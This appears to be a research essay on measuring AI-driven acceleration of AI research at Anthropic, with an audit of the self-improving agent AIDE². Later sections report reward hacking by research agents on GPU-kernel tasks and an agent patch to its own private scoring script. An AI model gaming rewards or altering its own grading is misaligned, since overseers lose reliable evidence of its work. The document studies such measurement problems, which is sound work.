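Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the 26% figure as a measure of the share of AI research and development, including research as well as code, that AI itself performs. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied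 how staff carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the role of AI on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). As of August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and performed none of the measured work with full autonomy.

The figure therefore describes the division of labor, as judged by the company's own models. Those models may overrate Claude's role. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The rise since February may also exaggerate the change in daily work, because a task counts toward the total only when AI's role changes from collaborating to leading.

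Even an accurate 26% would be compatible with very different speedups. Suppose staff complete 100 tasks a month, and AI then does 35 minor ones that nobody had bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 take as long as ever. If AI instead made 26% of the existing work instant, the speedup would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. If it also doubled the speed of everything else, the speedup would be 1/0.37, or 2.7.

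### From lines of code to research output

Code per engineer is closer to a measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much extra research that code implies. The simplest version of the estimate is

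U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding.

U depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding. An eightfold rise in output then implies that AI sped up coding greatly, which frees many hours for other work.

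That stability is a mathematical coincidence that occurs when M is near eight. Anthropic reported in its October filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. With M = 45, the same equations and range of assumptions give anything from 3.7 to 12.2, so the larger figure is a much worse guide to research output.

All these estimates also assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, Kwa's estimate for the second quarter falls to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little value because writing code has become so easy. Kwa has seen METR staff redo a project's entire statistical method just for one check. Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but presents it as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute.

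Even if researchers produce 2.5 times as much, the company's models need not improve 2.5 times as fast, because testing ideas takes compute. Kwa cites a rough model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

R&D speed = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a labor speedup of 2.8 multiplies R&D speed by about 1.8, and doubling it takes a labor speedup of about 3.5. People can also be a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

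### Felt and measured speedups

For individual tasks, a randomized trial can supply the missing comparison between work done with and without AI. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which issues (requests for fixes or features) a group of open-source developers could use AI to resolve. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Ten of them worked on both issues where AI was allowed and issues where it wasn't, and they added about 1.8 times as many lines of code when it was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). A company tracking only lines of code would have mistaken this slowdown for a speedup.

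The measured slowdown is out of date, since the developers were using much weaker models and it partly reflected their inexperience with AI. The gap between what developers felt and what was measured is still a reason for caution, and it has become harder to measure. According to Kwa, METR could not run a later trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools now help. A trial limited to people who don't mind giving up AI would probably underestimate how much the tools help, because those people may benefit least.

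METR has therefore also relied on surveys. In one (METR, 2026), respondents reported that AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They put this factor at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown at roughly the time of the March 2025 figure. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but METR also sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

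Anthropic's staff give higher numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true factor was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more skeptical. On a straightforward reading, the claim means that AI helps the company as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking.

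### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence on whether AI speeds up a whole company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the terms of the assessment. METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, with a combined effort equal to around two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the assessment, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

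*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

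| Analysis | Recent rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure when all developers' models are included: Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks.

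Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Adding newer, unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The index is a limited measure of research progress. Its tasks have clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of them. High scores on such tasks can also exaggerate usefulness. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of informal updates, that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

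METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other developers go faster. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Independent evaluators with good access are better than none, but outsiders can't repeat their analysis or correct their mistakes.

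Public records avoid this problem, and anyone can recheck them. Another METR note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, August 2026), examines public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that LLMs have raised the rate. But these series include only published discoveries, and the rate of discovery also depends on how many people are looking, so they can't replace data from inside a company.

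### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR considered whether more training compute caused the faster progress and is confident that it did not. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had since grown faster, and METR did not find that it had. METR then guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls its judgment of AI's share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

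Besides training compute, a company has R&D compute, which includes the chips that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute to match, and that accounting for this expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

In Greenblatt's model, the share of a speedup credited to AI depends on whether labor or compute is counted first. If AI doubles labor and the company also doubles its R&D compute, R&D speed doubles. Doubling labor alone would raise the speed to 2^0.55, or 1.46 times the old rate, so counting labor first credits AI with 46% of the gain. Doubling compute alone would raise it to 1.37 times the old rate, so counting compute first credits AI with the remaining 63%. Either split is even harder to interpret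 if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster. The split matters to regulators because limits on R&D compute would slow progress more if compute is responsible for much of the acceleration.

Better training methods could also explain faster progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's models showed a similar change about a year later. Large-scale reinforcement learning may therefore have given both companies the same one-time boost. The unreleased models don't rule this out, because the boost would be a lasting increase in the pace of improvement, not a single jump.

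METR accepts part of this objection, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but its reasons are redacted, so this claim is the part of the assessment that readers are least able to check.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, calculates how much more productive individual researchers must be if the estimate is right. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress without faster growth in training compute requires software advances to come two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, researchers must then be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas have run out. In Slack polls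 in October, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That is close to Cotra's figure, but Cotra's depends on a chain of assumptions and the polls were informal emoji votes, so the agreement adds little confidence.

None of this amounts to a system that builds its own successor. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

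### Two reviews and an early-warning threshold

METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating R&D. METR agreed with this conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate. An internal survey of model use had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

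The dispute in August was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its new risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

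The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as an early warning. According to Cotra, a model crosses the threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

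That reading is reasonable but not certain. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that this may have been an unusually slow period. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, so the ratio would be smaller if Anthropic had earlier progressed faster than that average. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the available data don't show whether the true factor is above or below 2.

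### The burden of proof

A scientist can leave the question there until someone runs a better experiment. A company deciding whether to tighten its safeguards can't, because continuing as before is also a decision. Let p be the probability that the acceleration is real, L the loss from failing to respond to a real one, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if p · L is greater than (1 − p) · C, or

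p > C / (C + L)

If missing a real acceleration would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should respond once the probability that the acceleration is real exceeds 10%. METR's evidence easily meets that standard, although it would not be enough to establish the cause in a scientific paper.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the response it is meant to justify. Extra monitoring or another outside review is a small burden, so weak evidence is enough. Halting development is a much larger burden, and Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is in front. A halt should therefore require stronger evidence, unless the potential loss from continuing is also much larger. If one standard of proof applied to every response, companies would take minor precautions too late or major ones too early.

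Reassuring claims also need evidence. Without a control group, it is as hard to show that AI hasn't doubled the pace of research as to show that it has. METR applied this principle in its February review when it rejected an argument for safety despite agreeing with the conclusion. The company has the data and chooses what to redact, so it is fair to expect the company to show that a threshold hasn't been crossed, rather than expect outsiders to show that it has. Otherwise, a company could avoid triggering its own safeguards by measuring less.

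### Experiments a company could run

Companies could replace much of this guesswork with experiments on their own staff. In the most direct kind, researchers list their tasks in advance, and a program randomly picks which ones they may do with AI. To avoid the refusals that stopped METR's trial, a company could compare its newest model with one from six months earlier. This measures only the newer model's added benefit, but that is what matters for judging whether each model speeds up work on the next. Reviewers who don't know which model the researchers used should assess the results, so that extra code does not count as extra progress.

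Large effects would not take long to detect. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of completion times, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 · s² / (ln speedup)²

tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the speedup. With s at 0.8, a doubling takes about 22 tasks per group, while a 20% speedup takes about 310. The trial would still miss any delays that arise when many fast researchers compete for the same reviewers or chips.

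A staggered rollout captures more of those effects. The company gives a new internal model to whole teams in random order, a few every two weeks, and compares teams with and without it over the same period. Suppose the first teams go from 10 useful experiments a month to 16, while the waiting teams go from 10 to 12. The model's effect is closer to 16/12, or 1.33, than to the 1.6 from a simple before-and-after comparison, which also counts gains from new hires and better methods that helped every team. The comparison only works if early teams don't get extra compute or share their AI-written tools with the teams still waiting. Most research also takes longer than a few weeks to show its value, so the method suits intermediate results better than finished models.

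Repeating past projects allows a longer comparison. Teams that did not work on the original project try to reach its result with different tools and budgets, and the company measures how long they take. The projects must be absent from the models' training data and from any code or documents the models can search. Otherwise, an apparent speedup may just be recall, as in Epoch AI's experiment with a published training method. The same design can separate the effect of AI from that of R&D compute. The invented figures below give each group's speed relative to teams with neither AI nor extra compute.

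| | Ordinary compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| With AI | 1.4 | 2.0 |

AI adds 0.4 with ordinary compute and 0.7 with double the compute, so part of its benefit depends on having the chips to test more ideas. When a company adopts AI and expands its compute in the same year, outsiders see only the first and last cells, which would not be enough to resolve Tadepalli's dispute with METR.

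Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organizations, who could assign the teams and check the results. A company could also publish the measured speedups and their uncertainty without describing the training methods behind them.

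## A worked audit of one self-improving research agent

A single AI agent is much easier to audit than a company, because researchers can copy it, rerun it and test it on tasks of their choice. AIDE², developed by Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, is a good example. Its developers ran many of the necessary tests themselves and reported the disappointing results along with the good ones.

### Two loops and two scores

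The inner loop of AIDE² is an ordinary research agent. It receives a working codebase and a metric, edits the code repeatedly, and sees a public score for each attempt. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, which covers both model calls and running the code. When the money runs out, the agent hands in one solution, which then receives a private score on data the agent never saw. The agent's grade is its average private score over the T selection tasks:

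g(a) = (1/T) · Σₜ (private score of agent a's solution to task t)

The system runs each task several times to reduce noise. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing heuristic algorithms for contest-style problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the code of the best version so far, and the rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well as more expensive models on the selection tasks at these budgets.

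The run began with AIDE₀, a simplified version of the AIDE agent. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which the company's staff had engineered over two years. It was also the main baseline.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the versions from steps 47 and 85, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, on four benchmarks not used in the run. Higher scores are better on all four, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

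| Benchmark | Tasks × seeds | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench Lite (programming contests) | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
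| WeatherBench 2 (a physics-based forecasting model) | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring solution and puts the full history of its attempts into most prompts. AIDE₈₅ instead chooses among five drafting strategies, favoring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues from its best solution with a different strategy. It replaces the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts about one-fiftieth the size of AIDE₀'s by the end of typical runs on two of the benchmarks.

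Srikanth and colleagues conclude that an AI research agent can improve its own research efficiency. In the terms used earlier, this is mainly a product claim, though they also claim that gains accumulated during the run. They do not claim that the loop produced a better improver.

### Comparison with simpler searches

The AIDE² paper does not compare AIDE₈₅ with simple searches such as independent refinement. Xu and colleagues made that comparison by running three searches under the AIDE² protocol for ALE-Bench Lite, with Gemini 3 Flash, a budget of five dollars per problem, and ten runs.

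| Search or agent | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FlashEvolve | Xu and colleagues | 1480 ± 61 |
| AIDE, reimplemented | Xu and colleagues | 1493 |
| Human-engineered agent | Srikanth and colleagues | 1511 ± 35 |
| AIDE₀ | Srikanth and colleagues | 1536 ± 33 |
| Independent refinement | Xu and colleagues | 1566 ± 51 |
| AIDE₈₅ | Srikanth and colleagues | 1790 ± 9 |

The differences among Xu and colleagues' three searches are within the noise. Independent refinement did about as well as an agent that people had spent two years developing, but AIDE₈₅ beat it by 224 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Xu and colleagues' five-dollar cap covered only tokens, while Weco's also covered running the programs. This slight difference in budget, if anything, favored the simple searches.

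Scores from two laboratories can differ because of hardware or scoring alone. But the reimplemented AIDE came within 43 points of AIDE₀, so the two setups seem similar enough for a gap of 224 points to be meaningful. Unlike ShinkaEvolve in the earlier comparisons, AIDE₈₅ clearly beat a simple search with the same model, at least on these ten problems.

### The strength of the human-engineered baseline

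On ALE-Bench, the human-engineered agent scored slightly lower than AIDE₀, a simplified version of an older agent, so beating the human-engineered agent there is not very impressive. The evidence that it is a strong baseline comes from FML-Bench, where it scored higher than six other research agents, although the leading agents' scores were close. Srikanth and colleagues left out a seventh agent because the benchmark's developers had designed it. AIDE₈₅ only tied with the human-engineered agent on FML-Bench, scoring 19.9 against 19.6.

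AIDE₈₅ also led by 0.014 on MLE-Bench, about one standard error, and by a wide but very uncertain margin on the single weather task. The paper's claim that AIDE₈₅ "matches or exceeds" the human-engineered agent is accurate, but only the ALE-Bench result shows a clear advantage.

The two sides also received unequal tuning. The loop had 99 attempts to adapt a harness to Gemini 3 Flash and to fixed budgets, but the paper describes no similar effort, such as ordinary HPO, for the human-engineered agent.

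AIDE₀'s prompts sometimes grew too long for the model to process, an obvious flaw that ordinary engineering could have fixed. It ended five of AIDE₀'s FML-Bench runs early, and 48 ALE-Bench runs in a separate test with larger budgets. Testing AIDE₀ with a shortened history and no other changes would show how much of the total gain came from fixing this flaw.

That ablation is missing, and Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which of AIDE₈₅'s components matter. The rule for avoiding solutions with lucky scores probably doesn't matter, because when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

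### The cost of the discovery run

All the agents had the same spending cap per run on three of the four benchmarks, and the same number of steps on FML-Bench. These comparisons leave out the cost of finding AIDE₈₅, and the paper gives no total cost for the eight-day run. That run included the outer agent's model calls and the grading of dozens of agents on every selection task.

With Gemini 3 Flash and $5 per problem, AIDE₈₅ scored 1790 on ALE-Bench. AIDE₀ needed the much stronger Claude Fable 5 and a $20 cap to reach 1796. Switching from the AIDE₀ setup to the AIDE₈₅ one could therefore save up to $15 per problem. If the discovery run had cost $30,000, an invented figure, saving the full $15 on each of 2,000 problems would cover it.

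To test whether the loop improves agents efficiently, another team could spend the same total on improving AIDE₀ through engineering, ordinary tuning or both.

### What people contributed

The eight-day run was autonomous, but people had already selected the tasks and budgets, written the starting agent and fixed the acceptance rule. Their largest contribution was probably the outer agent, which proposed all 99 rewrites. A useful control would replace that agent with Claude Opus 4.7 in a minimal harness. If the results were equally good, the two years of engineering would not have been necessary for the discovery.

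The outer agent also drew on published ideas. Many of its rejected proposals resemble known methods, such as majority voting or separate populations that exchange members. The rule AIDE₈₅ uses to choose a strategy dates from 2002. The run is therefore better evidence of skill at combining and testing known techniques than of invention, though this does not make the resulting agent less useful.

### Why seven accepted changes prove little

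Chen and colleagues' null loop, in which no proposal is a real improvement, would accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average. Seven acceptances is above that average, but about 11% of such loops would accept seven or more under the same assumptions.

Srikanth and colleagues completed two more runs, which accepted two and four changes, bringing the total for all three runs to 13. If the two additional runs had 99 proposals each, three null loops would accept 12.6 changes on average. The counts alone therefore give no reason to think that anything improved.

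Fewer than 99 proposals were valid, because rewrites with bugs received no grade. The paper marks these rewrites on a chart but does not state how many there were. The missing count hardly affects the comparison, since a null loop would accept 3.7 proposals on average even if only 59 were valid.

The timing of the accepted changes is slightly more encouraging. AIDE² accepted five changes after the tenth proposal, at steps 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, whereas a null loop would accept only about two. This is weak evidence, though, because someone looking for patterns after the fact can usually find one.

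The size of the gain is more informative. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, selection alone would raise the grade by about 2.51σ. For selection to explain the whole rise of 0.075, σ would have to be about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues do not report σ, but they describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between grades as within the noise. If σ were 0.007, selection would account for about a quarter of the gain, and if it were 0.015, for half. Grading AIDE₀ ten times would estimate σ directly and use far less compute than another full run.

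The acceptance rule does little to protect against luck. AIDE² tests only one rewrite per round, so it never picks the luckiest of several. But it reuses the same tasks in every round, which is the problem Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to address. The scores are hidden from the inner agent, but the outer agent sees every grade and can examine the evaluation output before writing its next proposal.

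Separating the two scores was still useful. About a quarter of the valid rewrites that the loop rejected had a higher public score than the version they would have replaced. A loop that used public scores would have accepted those rewrites, even though they did not improve the private score.

### Why the held-out results carry the claim

The loop did not use the four external benchmarks to choose which rewrites to keep, so a lucky grade could not raise an agent's score on them. AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four, by 7.4 standard errors on ALE-Bench, 3.5 on MLE-Bench, 3.4 on FML-Bench and 2.6 on WeatherBench 2. Programs scored the solutions on hidden tests or data, so the results also do not depend on grading by a language model.

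In one of the selection tasks, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed. AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. The patch was sensible, but it means that an agent's code could affect its own grading, and part of the rise to 0.778 may have come from the patch instead of better research. Regrading AIDE₀ and the human-engineered agent with the patched script would remove this uncertainty. The patch cannot explain better results on benchmarks with different scoring programs.

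The main limitation is the narrow range of tasks. The tasks in ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are new, but they belong to the same broad families as the selection tasks. Only WeatherBench 2 covers an unfamiliar domain, and it has one task with three runs per agent. Both new agents found the same kind of improvement to the forecasting model in every run, while AIDE₀ found a comparable one at most once. This result is striking for that task but provides little evidence about other sciences.

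Srikanth and colleagues also tested AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with two models that the loop had not used, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and report that the gains carried over. On MLE-Bench, however, AIDE₈₅ with Fable 5 scored within one standard error of AIDE₀ with the same model. Fable 5 was the strongest model on that benchmark and seems to have had little need for the better harness.

There is less evidence that gains accumulated, because the researchers tested only two of the seven accepted versions on these benchmarks. AIDE₄₇ was better than AIDE₀ on all four. Between AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, the ALE-Bench score rose by another 77 points, but the other three scores barely changed. Most of the gains that carried over to new tasks had therefore appeared by step 47.

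### Whether reward hacking fell

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the intended result. The agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, a kind of task that was not in the selection set. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster on its own but crashed or lost over half of its speedup during training.

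The rate was 55% for AIDE₀ (21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program), 39% for AIDE₄₇ (15), 32% for AIDE₈₅ (12) and 39% for the human-engineered agent (15). The fall from 21 to 12 suggests a real change, but the three-case difference between AIDE₈₅ and the human-engineered agent could easily be chance. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's July announcement, gives earlier figures of 63% for AIDE₀, 34% for AIDE₈₅ and 42% for the human-engineered agent. The rate for AIDE₀ therefore changed by 8 points between versions, about a third of the 23-point fall from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ in the later paper.

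The definition also counts honest failures, such as a kernel that works well alone but slows down when other programs compete for memory. An agent that never speeds up any kernel would have a rate of zero, so the rate is only meaningful alongside the speedups that survived in training.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues used a swap test, which they call the ignition test, to check whether a discovered agent was also better at improving agents. Every run started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be improved. The outer agent, which does the improving, was AIDE₄₇ in three runs and the human-engineered agent in three others. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. Runs led by AIDE₄₇ got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for those led by the human-engineered agent, but the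 researchers call the results inconclusive and do not claim that either agent is better.

Three runs on each side could have revealed only a large difference. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.023, nearly a third of the main run's gain. Detecting a difference of 0.01 with 80% probability would take about 16 runs on each side. At the main run's pace, those 32 runs would take about 130 days back to back.

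Even with more runs, the resulting agents would still need testing on held-out tasks, because the test compared the grades that guided the search. Comparing AIDE₄₇ with the human-engineered agent shows whether AIDE₄₇ could take over the outer role, but not whether the accepted rewrites made it a better improver than AIDE₀. Putting AIDE₀ in the outer role, with the same starting agent and budget, would test that directly. The difference might also be easier to detect, because AIDE₀ is weaker at ordinary research tasks.

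### The scorecard

The improver claim is marked "inconclusive" because the ignition test addressed it without settling it. The other four are supported, partly supported or untested.

| Claim | Mark for AIDE² | Main evidence | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: AIDE₈₅ is better than AIDE₀ | Supported | Higher scores on four held-out benchmarks with executable grading | AIDE₀ with a shortened history and tuned settings |
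| Accumulation: gains built up over the run | Partly supported | AIDE₄₇ improved on all four benchmarks; AIDE₈₅ added a clear gain on only one | The other five accepted versions on the same benchmarks |
| Repeatability: new runs also produce better agents | Untested | Two more runs accepted changes, but the paper reports no held-out tests of their final agents | Final agents from all three runs on the four benchmarks |
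| Improver gain: a discovered agent is a better improver | Inconclusive | Average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, with three runs on each side | AIDE₀ and AIDE₄₇ as outer agents, with more runs and held-out tests |
| Compounding: improver gains grow | Untested | No series of improvers compared from the same start | Repeated swap tests, if one first shows a clear gain |

The blank version below works for other systems. A "yes" to any question counts in favor of the claim. A claim is supported if every answer in its row is "yes", and partly supported if the central experiment was favorable but some answers are "no". It is untested if nobody has run the central experiment, and inconclusive if the result could easily have gone either way. A "no" in the top row weakens all the other marks.

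| Claim | Questions |
|---|---|
| Any claim | Do the developers say exactly what changed, what stayed fixed and which tasks the claim covers? Do they list every run, its full cost and all human help? Was the system unable to influence its own grading? |
| Product | Does the final system beat the initial one on tasks that played no part in any choice? Is the grader free of the development judge's biases? Did both systems have the same model, budget and tuning effort? Does the final system also beat a simple search at the same cost? |
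| Accumulation | Did the developers test several versions from the same run on the same held-out tasks? Do the later versions keep improving by more than the noise? |
| Repeatability | Did the developers rerun the whole loop from the same start, preferably at least five times? Did they test every final system on held-out tasks and report the spread? |
| Improver gain | Did an earlier and a later improver work on identical copies of the same system with the same budget? Did the later one produce better successors on held-out tasks, by more than the variation between runs? |
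| Compounding | Did the developers compare a series of improvers in this way? Did the gain from one improver to the next grow, even after counting the cost of developing each one? |
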